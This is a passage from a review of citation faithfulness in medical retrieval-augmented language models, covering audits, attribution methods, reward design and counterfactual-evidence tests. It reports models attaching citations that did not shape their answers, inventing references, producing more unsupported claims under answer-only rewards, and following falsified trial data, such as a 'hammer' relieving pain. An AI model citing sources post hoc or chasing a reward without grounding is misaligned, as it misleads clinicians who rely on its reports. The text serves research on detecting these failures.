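They then put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 and asked for citations in seven formats. When the models had to cite bare PMIDs, every number led to a real record, but Med-V1 found no support for the claim in 96.3% of GPT-4o's cases and 85.7% of GPT-5's. In one case, GPT-5 cited the PMID of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers. This agrees with what HEG-TKG's developers found when they asked models for PMIDs without supplying any papers.

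The models did better when they wrote out the authors, title and journal. In the three most successful of these formats, 61% to 83% of citations matched a PubMed record, compared with about half or fewer in two others. Across all five, Med-V1 found no support for the claim in 43–56% of GPT-4o's matched citations and 45–53% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was therefore hardly more reliable per citation, and a clinician would have much more to check because it made 19 to 36 claims per answer, depending on the format, compared with 5 to 7 for GPT-4o.

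### Published guidelines as a human baseline

These failure rates are hard to interpret without knowing how often human authors cite papers that do not support their claims. Jin and colleagues made a rough estimate by running Med-V1 on 6,152 clinical guideline articles published between 2015 and 2025. They extracted about 57,000 statements that each cite a single source and compared each one with its source's title and abstract.

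Med-V1 rated 54.2% of the sources as at least partly supporting the statements that cited them, about 5% as contradicting them, and about 41% as doing neither. By the same measure, 46% of the guidelines' citations lacked support. That share is within the range for GPT-5's matched citations and close to the result of HEG-TKG's audit, which also relied on abstracts.

Abstracts probably often omit the detail for which a guideline cites a paper, since it is unlikely that nearly half of the citations in published guidelines are wrong. If so, audits based only on abstracts exaggerate how often LLMs miscite, by an amount that can be measured only by reading the full papers. The comparison with guidelines does not excuse the LLM citations that matched no record at all, because such citations should be very rare in a published guideline.

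The contradictions are more serious. In a manual check by Jin and colleagues, two reviewers examined 100 of the flagged statements, half rated as partial contradictions and half as strong ones, and confirmed only 32. In the other cases, the software had extracted an unclear claim, the abstract lacked the necessary detail, Med-V1 had made a mistake, or there was some other explanation.

Of the 32 confirmed cases, 17 concerned whether a treatment works. One guideline stated that leg exercises before knee replacement improved physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the small trial it cited found no lasting benefit over that period. Another document called childhood obesity the most common risk factor for cardiovascular and metabolic disease, but its source reported a weak negative association between childhood body mass index and metabolic measures once the analysis adjusted for body mass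 index.

If this sample is typical, roughly 1.5% of the guidelines' single-source statements contradict the paper they cite. The true rate could be higher, since nobody reviewed the statements that Med-V1 did not flag. A contradicted statement may still be correct, because other papers may support it. For automated audits in general, it matters more that reviewers rejected two out of three flags. A hospital could use such a tool to choose which citations a person should check, but could not rely on the flags alone to count errors.

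### What physicians found at each stage of retrieval

An audit of finished answers cannot show whether a missing source was never retrieved or was retrieved but the LLM did not use it. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, evaluated retrieval and the LLM's use of the retrieved passages separately. GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 questions with and without retrieved passages. Half the questions came from real patients and half were in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments on the answers.

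Each question came with a reference answer, divided into the statements a good answer must contain. The system searched PubMed, Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, medical textbooks and other sources, and gave the model 16 passages. A passage counted as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the required statements.

Only 22% of the passages met this standard, and for 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. Together, the passages covered 33% of the required statements. The search did worst on the exam questions, where coverage was 26%. These questions, which describe a patient's history and symptoms in detail, are the closest in this experiment to a diagnostic case.

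The models then had to choose which passages to cite. Of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited, 41% were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages available. Llama's figures were 43% and 28%. If the models had chosen at random, about 22% of the passages they cited would have been relevant. Both did much better than that but still cited more irrelevant passages than relevant ones.

Ten percent of GPT-4o's references and 38% of Llama's came from none of the supplied passages. The researchers could not find 77% of Llama's extra references anywhere online, so supplying real documents does not stop a small model from inventing others.

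Retrieval also did not improve the answers. When the models were given retrieved passages, the share of answers free of factual errors fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. Both models also covered slightly fewer of the required statements. GPT-4o's drop was 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately on what was factually correct, so this is better evidence that standard retrieval did not help than that it did harm.

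Individual errors show that the passages sometimes did change the answer and made it worse. GPT-4o judged a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL to be normal without passages but abnormal with them, apparently because one passage gave an upper limit of 25, which did not apply to the case. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, Llama received passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy and described her instead of the plant.

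Kim and colleagues improved the results by training a filter on the experts' judgments to remove irrelevant passages, and by having the model write a first answer, which they then used as the search query. Together, these changes raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 percentage points on one set of exam questions and GPT-4o's by up to 6.6 points on another. GPT-4o gained nothing on three easier sets, where it already scored well.

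Like DeepRare's second search, searching with the model's own answer tends to return passages about the model's initial diagnosis and is less likely to introduce a disease missing from its output.

### Citing before or after the answer

*MedCite* directly compares ways of attaching citations. Wang and colleagues used biomedical questions with known answers and a collection of 24.6 million PubMed records. They measured citation recall, which is the share of statements that the cited documents, read together, fully support. They also measured citation precision, which is the share of citations that at least partly support their statement.

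Models cited poorly from parametric memory. Two smaller models produced references that were wrong, invented or badly formatted. GPT-4o formatted its references well, but they all dated from before 2018.

The main comparison covers three methods. In the first, the model receives documents and cites them as it writes. In the second, the model writes its answer without documents, then a search finds papers for each statement and an LLM picks citations from them. The third, MedCite, does both and merges the two lists of citations. The table gives GPT-4o's results, in per cent, on two question sets, BioASQ and PubMedQA.

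| Method | BioASQ: correct answers | Recall | Precision | PubMedQA: correct answers | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents before the answer | 92.6 | 53.9 | 57.3 | 75.6 | 51.3 | 55.3 |
| Search after the answer | 87.7 | 79.6 | 81.0 | 50.6 | 75.9 | 82.4 |
| Both | 92.6 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 75.6 | 84.5 | 89.4 |

Searching afterwards produced much better citations but worse answers. With this method, GPT-4o answered only about half of the PubMedQA questions correctly, yet 82% of its citations supported the statements beside them. Wang and colleagues explain that a document can support a statement that is irrelevant to the question.

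The pattern also appeared when Wang and colleagues kept the later search the same and varied only how Llama-3 wrote its answers. Giving it retrieved documents raised its accuracy from 71% to 83% but lowered citation recall from 59% to 49%. Recall may have dropped because answers based on documents contain more specific findings that only a few papers report, and fewer of the well-known facts that many papers support.

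The best search method depended on the purpose. For finding citations for finished statements, the keyword method BM25 had a recall of 78%, compared with 66% for a vector method. For a claim about chlorotoxin, a component of scorpion venom, the vector method returned a paper on calitoxin, a different toxin. The names and topics are similar, but the paper does not support the claim. A keyword search is less likely to confuse the two.

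MedCite scores highest on both answers and citations, so a developer who wants checkable statements has good reason to use it. But much of its advantage in citation quality comes from papers it retrieves after the model has written the answer, which cannot have influenced that answer. MedCite merges these with the papers it retrieved earlier, so a reader cannot tell which ones could have influenced the answer.

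### What evaluations of medical RAG usually measure

Most developers of medical RAG systems do not report this much about their citations. In August 2026, Zhao, Miao and colleagues published *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a scoping review of 157 studies. Only 47 studies (30%) tested the search separately from the final answer, and 41 (26%) tested whether answers were grounded in the retrieved evidence. Fewer still, 22 (14%), checked the evidence at a fine-grained level, as SourceCheckup does with single statements.

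People judged the outputs in 94 of the 157 studies, but only 26 of those 94 reported how well the judges agreed. Forty-one studies used LLMs as judges, and 15 of these took steps to limit the LLMs' biases. Of the 27 studies that used graphs, six evaluated how the graph was built. In 140 studies, all testing took place offline, away from clinical work.

The review's category "grounding and faithfulness" is about whether the evidence supports the claims, not citation faithfulness. The review was not designed to map tests that remove a source to see whether the answer changes, though some of the studies may have included such tests under another heading.

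### Support without influence

Kim and colleagues report one result that bears on how much the cited passages influenced the answers. GPT-4o's statements were correct 97.1% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 95.2% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. GPT-4o probably knew many of these facts already and added a passage that happened to be in the prompt. But the experts judged relevance against the reference answer, so a passage they called irrelevant could still have supported, or even supplied, the less important statement that cited it. The difference was larger for Llama (93.8% against 85.5%), which suggests that the smaller model relied more on its passages or was more easily misled by them.

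Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, try to estimate how much of an answer could come from parametric memory. Their system splits an answer into claims, as SourceCheckup does, and a set of small LLMs checks each claim against the retrieved passages. They then repeat the check without the passages and count the claims that the LLMs still accept. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also splits answers into claims, but does so to correct them.

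This count reflects the checkers' knowledge, which may differ from the LLM's. It also cannot show whether the LLM that wrote the answer took a claim from memory or from a passage.

SourceCheckup would score the coeliac answer at 80% per statement whether the chatbot read both pages before writing or wrote from memory and looked for pages afterwards. Only a counterfactual test could distinguish the two cases.

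## Testing and training a model's reliance on the documents it cites

One way to detect a citation to a document that didn't influence the answer is to plant the answer's words in a document that doesn't support them and see whether the model cites it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), the published version of their 2024 preprint, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues tested one model this way on general-knowledge questions.

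### Planting an answer in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion weights that was specially trained to answer from documents with citations. They chose it as a favourable case for faithful citation. They gave it 1,444 questions from real users that Wikipedia could answer, with five retrieved passages for each.

Command-R+ predicts which passages are relevant, predicts which ones it will cite, writes an answer without citations, and then rewrites it with them. The model cited every passage it had predicted it would cite in 820 answers, but cited fewer in 522. A citation typically covered about four tokens, often just a name.

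The researchers asked Command-R+ who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*, and it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited passages. They then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and put it in the prompt with the original five passages. The model gave the same answer, but now cited the Nixon passage alongside passages 1 and 2. The researchers counted this as post-rationalization, because the Nixon passage does not state who played the part.

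They repeated the procedure with two other kinds of passage, both of which the search had returned for the question itself. In those tests the altered passage replaced the original.

| Passage that received the words | Questions | Same statement returned | Altered passage cited for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
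| Cited for a different statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The often-quoted "up to 57%" is the 273 out of 476 in the middle row. The researchers left out the other 226 questions because the new answer no longer contained the old statement, so the citations couldn't be compared. The figure is 39% of all 702 questions. The paper's abstract describes the 57% as a share of citations, but it measures how often a trap worked. The rate among the model's ordinary citations could be much lower or higher.

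The trap also detects something slightly different from strict post-rationalization, in which the answer comes from parametric memory. In the *Rocky* example, the model may have read the actor's name in passage 1 and then added the Nixon passage because the same name appeared there. The extra citation would be worthless, but the answer would still have come from a document. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Command-R+ attaches citations partly by matching words, but much weaker evidence about where the answers came from.

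The 57% may also include cases in which the altered passage really supplied the answer. For example, a passage about the cast of *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" comes close to answering the question. To check for this, the researchers took the 273 cases and gave the model the altered passage alone. It reproduced the statement in 57 of them, compared with 111 when it received only the passages it had originally cited. Excluding those 57 cases leaves 216 of 476, or 45%. The check is rough because the model's wording evidently changes easily with the prompt. Even with the original passages, it did not reproduce most of the statements.

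### What carries over to diagnosis

These percentages can't be applied to a diagnostic system. They come from one model, which is now more than two years old. The answers to the questions it was given are mostly short and appear word for word in Wikipedia, unlike a patient's diagnosis.

The gap between 12% and 57% probably does carry over to medicine, because a medical search mostly returns passages on related diseases, and Command-R+ fell into the trap most often under similar conditions. The name of a disease also appears in many passages that give no reason to diagnose it. For example, a review of Guillain-Barré syndrome will mention CIDP to explain how the two differ, and a model that cites by matching names could cite that review for a diagnosis of CIDP.

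It is harder to guess how often a diagnosis comes from parametric memory, though the rate probably depends on how rare the disease is. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either leave out the citation or give "model memory" as the source. DeepRare does something like this when it lists an LLM's own suggestion among its references. But the model would have to report correctly where its answer came from, and that report can be as unfaithful as a citation.

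### Measuring the influence of documents inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can measure its reliance on documents directly, without using its citations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) presents MIRAGE, a two-step method for doing this.

Before an LLM writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. MIRAGE computes these probabilities once with the retrieved passages in the prompt and once without them, keeping the question and the words already written the same. The difference between the two sets of probabilities at position i is

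m_i = Σ_v P_with(v) · ln[P_with(v) / P_without(v)]

where the sum runs over all possible tokens v. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero if the passages make no difference and grows as the probabilities move apart.

Suppose a model has written "The most likely diagnosis is" for a patient with weak legs, and consider three options for what comes next.

| Next word | With passages | Without passages |
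|---|---|---|
| Lambert-Eaton | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Myasthenia | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Then m = 0.80 ln(4) + 0.15 ln(0.214) + 0.05 ln(0.5) = 1.109 − 0.231 − 0.035 = 0.843. The passages changed the diagnosis. If the probabilities without passages had been 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, m would have been about 0.01, and the model would have named Lambert-Eaton syndrome even without the passages.

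The second step traces a large shift to particular passages. MIRAGE takes the word the model wrote, y, and the word it would have written without the passages, y*. For each word j in the passages it calculates

a_j = ‖∇_j [p(y) − p(y*)]‖

The gradient ∇_j measures how fast the difference between the two probabilities changes when the vector for word j changes slightly. If the words "calcium channel antibodies" in passage 2 have by far the highest values, MIRAGE cites passage 2 for "Lambert-Eaton". In practice, it keeps either the three highest-scoring words or the top 5%.

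Qi and colleagues compared the results with human judgments on 1,144 short answers in five languages. MIRAGE matched the annotators' judgments 83% of the time without tuning and 87% after tuning on 142 examples, using the top 5% of words. An entailment model with 11 billion weights, working from English translations, reached 84%. On longer answers by two small LLMs, an entailment model scored MIRAGE's citations higher overall than the LLMs' own, clearly for one LLM and only slightly for the other.

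These comparisons are reassuring about quality, but the annotators and the entailment model judged whether a passage supports the answer. A perfect measure of influence should differ from their judgments whenever a supporting passage did not influence the answer. In one such disagreement, an LLM wrote that entering a code on a library's alarm keypad prevents false alarms, whereas in the retrieved passage the code stops an alarm that has already gone off. The LLM and the entailment model both attributed the sentence to that passage, but MIRAGE attributed it to none.

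Keeping the earlier words fixed can hide a document's influence on a diagnosis. Suppose the model uses a paper to interpret a patient's antibodies and writes "She has antibodies to calcium channels, which points to". Those words make "Lambert-Eaton" a likely continuation with or without the paper. MIRAGE would detect the paper's influence on the earlier words but might find almost none on the diagnosis.

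The untuned version also uses a relative threshold, flagging words that score at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer. If every score in an answer were a hundred times smaller, it would flag the same words, so an answer written almost entirely from memory can still receive citations. The gradient score also doesn't distinguish evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it, so a sentence with evidence against Lambert-Eaton syndrome can score as high as one that supports it.

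Qi and colleagues tested only models with at most 7 billion weights, and they did not test medical questions. They also note that the choice of gradient method can affect how faithful the results are. For many medical systems, the more immediate obstacle is that a hospital using a commercial model such as GPT-4.1 cannot compute gradients inside it. DeepRare's usual host, DeepSeek-V3, has public weights, but DeepRare's final prompt contains the host's own earlier answers instead of the retrieved pages, so the trace would stop at those answers.

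### Deep-DxSearch: rewards for finding the right disease

Developers can also try to train a model to rely on its sources, usually through reinforcement learning. The LLM attempts the same case several times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts with above-average scores more likely, so what the model learns depends on the scoring criteria.

*End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used this method for Deep-DxSearch. Deep-DxSearch learns when to search and what to search for, whereas DeepRare follows a fixed workflow. It can take five actions: reason about the case, look up the typical symptoms of suspected diseases, match the patient with earlier patients, search the literature, and diagnose.

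Each of Deep-DxSearch's three search actions has its own store. The look-up store links 16,371 diseases to their symptoms. The links for rare diseases come from Orphanet, and those for common diseases come from DeepSeek-V3's summaries of medical websites. The matching store holds 155,442 patient records, and the literature store holds 23.9 million PubMed abstracts, 3.3 million Wikipedia entries and 18 textbooks. Another LLM condenses the search results before Deep-DxSearch receives them.

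The score for one attempt, limited to the range from 0 to 1, is

σ_total = σ_f · σ_div · (0.3 σ_m + 0.3 σ_s + 0.4 σ_d)

- σ_f is 1 if the output follows the required format and 0 otherwise.
- σ_div falls below 1 if the attempt follows a sequence of actions that has become too common in training.
- σ_m, for matching, is 0.5 if a retrieved patient had the true disease, minus 0.1 for each matching attempt. It drops to zero if the model repeats a query without changing at least two symptoms.
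- σ_s, for searching, is the cube root of the share of words in the true disease's name that also appear among the disease terms from the search.
- σ_d, for the diagnosis, is 0.2 + 0.6 × (similarity to the true diagnosis) + σ_m.

These weights apply in the last of four training stages. The earlier stages concentrate on searching, matching and diagnosing in turn.

Suppose the model finds a patient with the true disease on its first match, retrieves the disease's full name in its search, and gives the right diagnosis. Then σ_m is 0.4, σ_s is 1 and σ_d is 1.2, for a total of 0.90. A model that makes the same searches but ignores the results and gives the right diagnosis from parametric memory also scores 0.90, because no term in the formula depends on whether the results affected the answer.

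The formula strongly rewards searching. A correct diagnosis with no search scores 0.32, while a completely wrong diagnosis after the successful searches above scores 0.66. Zheng and colleagues reward searches that find the right disease so heavily because they regard good evidence as a precondition for a good diagnosis. In their experiments, removing the rewards for evidence lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on common diseases and 10.9 on rare ones.

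With MedGemma-27B as its LLM, Deep-DxSearch ranked the true disease first in 42.2% of common-disease cases and 52.5% of rare-disease cases, compared with 23.0% and 34.0% for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o scored 18.8% on the common diseases by itself and 24.0% with access to the same stores, so access explains little of the difference. But these test cases came from the same datasets as the training cases. On rare-disease patients from Xinhua Hospital, whose cases the developers had kept out of training, Deep-DxSearch scored 46.3%, barely above the 45.1% for an untrained system in which several LLMs confer.

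### Does Deep-DxSearch use what it finds?

Some of the paper's other experiments bear on this indirectly. In one, Zheng and colleagues looked at cases where the retrieved material included both the true disease and plausible alternatives. Deep-DxSearch had the true disease among its first five suggestions in 71.1% of these cases, compared with 45% for a version trained only on final answers. The rewards for evidence therefore seem to have made the model better at picking the right disease out of the retrieved material, though part of the difference could come from better diagnosis in general.

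The researchers also removed whole stores. Without patient records, accuracy fell by 5.5 points on common diseases and 4.1 on rare ones. Without the literature, it fell by 3.2 and 1.1 points. (Another table in the paper gives much larger losses for rare diseases, including 17.46 points without patient records, apparently from a different calculation.) The system therefore depends on its stores, but for rare diseases it depends least on the one that contains publications. DeepRare showed a similar pattern on some datasets.

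A test for leaked answers also helps show how much a diagnosis can depend on individual sources. The researchers removed patient records that closely resembled the test case and report that removing the most similar ones made a negligible difference. That is true for most of their datasets but not for RareBench, a collection of rare-disease cases that includes MME and RAMEDIS. There, removing the most similar 1.2% of records lowered accuracy from 71.4% to 64.3%. RareBench contributed only about 70 test cases, so the drop amounts to roughly five patients, whose diagnoses may have been determined by a handful of near-identical records.

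When the researchers added irrelevant documents, Deep-DxSearch kept a 10% lead in accuracy over the version trained on final answers alone. They present this as robustness, but as with HEG-TKG's 15 false statements, it could also mean that the model makes little use of the documents.

Three physicians also diagnosed 150 cases with and without help. Their average accuracy was 45.6% unaided, 60.9% with DeepSeek-R1 and 69.1% with Deep-DxSearch. They rated the transparency of Deep-DxSearch's reasoning at 4.2 out of 5, against 3.3 for DeepSeek-R1, but Deep-DxSearch took longer to use because they had to read the evidence. In a separate review of 942 reasoning and look-up steps, physicians found about 99% at least valid. These results are useful for a clinic, but a physician who reads a sensible chain of steps cannot tell whether the diagnosis would have changed without those steps.

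### MedAgent-R1: what happens when only the answer counts

Rewarding only correct answers can make citations worse. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a small LLM, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical exam questions by searching clinical guidelines, drug labels, a knowledge graph and PubMed abstracts. Each search result is a numbered "observation". The model then writes a short evidence summary, in which it must cite an observation for every claim, and gives its answer.

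The researchers compared three versions of the model. The supervised version learned by imitating about 38,000 worked examples, selected for correct answers and well-supported claims. They made the other two by training this version further with reinforcement learning, one with a reward for correct answers only and one with a reward that also depended on a check of the citations. GPT-5.5 judged whether each cited observation supported its claim.

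| Version | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Rewarded for answers and support | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Chen and colleagues call the last column the fabrication rate, although it includes true statements with no citation. The answer-only reward improved accuracy by five points and nearly doubled this rate. A model with twice as many weights showed almost the same pattern, with a fabrication rate of 30.5% under the answer-only reward and 4.3% under the full reward. Two physicians who checked 300 cited claims confirmed a large difference between the versions trained with these two rewards.

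The full reward is

R = r_acc · 1[r_faith > 0] + 0.2 r_valid + 0.5 r_faith + 0.1 r_concise

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer, r_valid is the share of searches that return something relevant, and r_concise is a penalty for searching too often. For r_faith, an entailment model estimates the probability that each claim follows from an observation it cites. r_faith is the average of these scores if every claim scores above 0.7, and −0.5 otherwise. A value of −0.5 makes the bracket 0, so the correct answer receives no reward.

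Two attempts can both reach the right answer after three relevant searches and still earn very different rewards. If the three claims score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, r_faith is 0.90 and the total reward is about 1.61. If the last claim scores 0.40 instead, the total falls to about −0.09. A reward based only on correct answers would be the same for both. The bracket has a large effect. Without it, and with the rest of the formula unchanged, 12.8% of claims were uncited or unsupported.

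The paper illustrates the difference with a 62-year-old man who has newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes and had a heart attack two years earlier. Both versions trained by reinforcement learning recommended metformin with empagliflozin. The version rewarded only for its answers retrieved a single guideline passage and added, without a citation, that drugs in empagliflozin's class had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial actually found a 14% reduction in those events and a 38% reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The fully trained version retrieved a summary of the trial and correctly reported the 38% as the reduction in cardiovascular deaths.

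This reward still checks whether the evidence supports the model's claims rather than whether it influenced the decision. In the fully trained version's record of the same case, the guideline passage recommends two classes of drug but does not name empagliflozin, yet the model's next query already includes the name. The model therefore chose empagliflozin, most likely from parametric memory, before it found the trial it cites for that choice. The attempt earns full marks because the claims follow from the observations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can enforce grounding in the evidence but not the evidence's causal influence on the decision.

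### Swapping the evidence

However, they measured that influence separately on 800 questions. In one condition, they replaced every search result with results for a different question, and in another, they replaced the results with a notice that the search had found nothing.

| Version | Normal results | Irrelevant results | No results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
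| Rewarded for correct answers only | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
| Rewarded for answers and support | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

The version rewarded only for correct answers lost about 5 points when its evidence became irrelevant, and the fully trained version lost about 17. Chen and colleagues conclude that the fully trained version depends on what it retrieves, while the other makes little use of it.

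The size of these losses is uncertain because the columns seem to compare different sets of questions. The "normal" figures are identical to the averages over the full exam collections, which contain about 7,000 questions, and they do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 800. But the two altered conditions appear to use the same 800 questions, and in those conditions the fully trained version scored 11 to 13 points below the one rewarded only for answers. The two versions do about equally well under normal conditions, so the main conclusion, that training a model to make supported claims also made its answers depend more on the documents, probably holds.

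A model may score lower because it hedges when its documents are useless, even if it does not normally take its answers from them. The prompt includes an instruction to state when evidence is insufficient, and training a model to claim only what its sources support may also make it hedge. The test would count a hedge as a wrong answer. Hedging would still be a form of dependence on the documents, and arguably a desirable one, but it differs from letting a paper determine which answer to give.

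The fully trained version still answered 54.63% of the questions correctly with no evidence. Some of those answers were lucky guesses, since most of the questions offer four options, but the model could evidently have answered many questions without the documents it cites. We can't tell which ones from the 4.7% rate of uncited or unsupported claims.

A developer could reward reliance directly by running each training case twice, with and without the cited passage, and raising the score when the answer becomes less probable without it. But a model could also earn this reward by getting worse at diagnosis when it doesn't have the passage. MedAgent-R1 may already show a mild version of this effect, since its fully trained version did worse without evidence than the supervised version it started from. This would matter in practice because medical searches often return nothing relevant, as Kim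 and colleagues found.

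## What models do with false evidence and with evidence about the wrong drug or disease

Relying on documents helps only if they are true and concern the right drug or disease. MedAgent-R1 was tested with irrelevant search results and with no results, but not with false ones. False results are a harder test because they appear to answer the question.

### Trials of hammers and heroin

In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) built a test set, MedCounterFact, from reports of real clinical trials by changing the name of the treatment and leaving the results unchanged.

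They started with 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, in which experts summarise the trials on a medical question. Each question asks whether some outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another. It comes with the abstracts or full texts of the relevant trials, about two on average. GPT-5-mini then replaced every mention of the treatment, in the question and in the trials, with one of four substitutes:

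- an invented word, such as "blirbex"
- a real treatment, such as insulin, that usually has nothing to do with the condition
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball or a SIM card
- a poison or illegal drug, such as mustard gas or heroin, with the words "toxic dose" added where an overdose can kill

GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the poison versions, which left 809 altered items. Nine models answered them, from open models with about 7 billion weights to Llama-3.1 with 405 billion, along with GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered with only the question, with the trials added, with the trials and an instruction to be sceptical, and with the trials and an instruction to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer. It could always answer "uncertain".

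In one of the original trials, 219 children with ear infections received ibuprofen, acetaminophen or a placebo. After 48 hours, 7% of the ibuprofen group were still in pain, compared with 25% of the placebo group. The altered version replaced "ibuprofen" with "hammer". HuatuoGPT-o1, a model with extra medical training, cited the trial and concluded that the hammer relieved pain better than the placebo.

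This was typical. Mo and colleagues measured how often a model's answer matched the Cochrane experts' answer for the real treatment. When the models had the trials, this rate hardly changed after the substitution, whether the new treatment was an invented word or a nerve gas. It fell substantially only when the models had no trials to read. In a subset the researchers analysed separately, 40% to 60% of answers matched the experts' in every category. A model that always answered "no difference" would match 46% of the time, so the differences between conditions matter more than the match rates themselves.

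Telling the models to be sceptical made them answer "uncertain" more often, but for real treatments too. Even with this instruction, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was on average less than 13 percentage points higher for the altered trials than for the real ones. Telling the models to act as experts made no difference. Larger models were no more cautious than smaller ones.

The outputs also contained few signs of doubt. With poisons and illegal drugs, up to 80% of them expressed no hesitation about the treatment. Other outputs mentioned something odd but explained it away. One suggested that a SIM card might be a flat and possibly absorbable material. Outright objections were rare, though one output questioned an article that included cocaine in a treatment for HIV. A clinician would have seen no warning in the models' own probabilities either, since the median probability of the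 chosen answer was above 0.9 even under the sceptical instruction.

### Why following the evidence is not enough

Some of these answers are more reasonable than they look, because the instructions define "higher" and "lower" by what the evidence shows and reserve "uncertain" for weak or missing data. Only the sceptical version also tells the model to lean towards "uncertain" when the evidence seems implausible. A careful reader might take "hammer" as a code name and report the result. Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done this, since it wrote "hammer (ibuprofen)" before answering that pain relief was higher.

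This cannot explain everything, because Mo and colleagues found much the same pattern when the models could answer in their own words. A model that took "heroin" for a code name could also have said so. Some of the failures occurred without false evidence. When given no trials, GPT-5-mini answered in free text that the nerve agent sarin did no more for patients' health than support for managing their own condition, and it described trial results that it had not received.

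HuatuoGPT-o1 is a version of Qwen2.5-7B with further medical training, so comparing the two gives some idea of what that training changes. In an article about a trial on CIDP, the nerve disease that HEG-TKG also covers, "liver transplantation" replaced plasma exchange, a treatment that filters the blood. Qwen's response pointed out that the article described plasma exchange under another name. It answered "uncertain", though partly because it misread the trial's design. HuatuoGPT-o1 concluded that the transplant worked and repeated that most patients who responded relapsed within a week or so of stopping it, even though a transplant is not a treatment that patients can stop. These are only two responses, but over the whole test set the medical training did not make HuatuoGPT-o1's answers more cautious.

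Mo and colleagues also examined how Qwen represents the word "toaster". They trained a small classifier to distinguish treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal vector for each word, and it was about 95% accurate. After "toaster" had appeared about six times in the altered trials, the classifier consistently labeled it a treatment. Inserting "toaster" into random sentences from other trials did not have this effect. The analysis covers one word in one model, and the classifier may have detected only that "toaster" appeared where a treatment usually does. But the finding is consistent with the other results, in which the text in the prompt quickly outweighed what the model had learned about the word.

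These citations would do well in a test of influence, because the trials changed the models' answers and the answers followed the reported results. MedCounterFact therefore shows that advice can be dangerous even when its citations are faithful. Its questions are about treatment rather than diagnosis, but a diagnostic system that follows its documents this closely would be just as vulnerable to a fraudulent or corrupted paper.

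### Real evidence about another drug

A model can also mislead readers with documents that are entirely true. In *Deceptive Grounding*, Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026) studied answers that present clinical evidence about one drug as evidence about another. The title is their name for this error. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the reader and does not imply that the model intends to deceive.

This error can go unnoticed even when each claim is checked against its source. In an invented example, a doctor asks whether a new drug, X, prevents relapses of an autoimmune disease. The search finds a short description of X and a trial of an older drug, Y, which acts on the same receptor as X. The system recommends X and gives three reasons.

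| Statement in the answer about X | What the cited document reports | Does the passage support the statement? | Is the evidence about X? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug blocks the receptor | X blocks the receptor | Yes | Yes |
| In a trial of 412 patients, treatment cut relapses by 40% | Y cut relapses by 40% in 412 patients | Yes | No |
| Serious infections occurred in 3% of treated patients | 3% of patients taking Y had serious infections | Yes | No |

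Each statement is accurate on its own. The error is in how the statements relate to the question, which a program that compares one sentence with one passage doesn't check. Even if the answer named X in every sentence, the check could still fail, because a passage from the middle of a paper may mention only "the treatment group", with the drug named in the title.

Caruzzo and colleagues may go too far in considering the error invisible to existing checks of faithfulness, hallucination and citations. A program that first replaced "treatment" with "X" and then read the whole paper could catch the mistake in the example. A doctor who opened the paper and read its title with the question in mind would probably catch it too. But people often check less than that. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* warns that a clinician who looks up a PMID may find a real paper and not notice that it concerns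 another disease. The mistake is even easier to miss when the paper covers the right disease and a closely related drug.

Removing the trial of Y from the prompt would probably remove the 40% figure from the answer, so a counterfactual test would show a strong influence. If the test of support considered only the single sentence, the citation could meet all three of Wallat and colleagues' conditions for faithfulness. Another test is therefore needed to check whether the evidence concerns the drug or disease in question.

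### How often the wrong drug's evidence appears

Caruzzo and colleagues measured the error in 13 models with a factorial benchmark, which varies several conditions in combination to show what each contributes and which combination causes the most errors. Under the most difficult conditions, the models made the error in 8% to 87% of cases, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. Because the researchers designed these conditions to provoke the error, the figures do not estimate how often it happens in practice.

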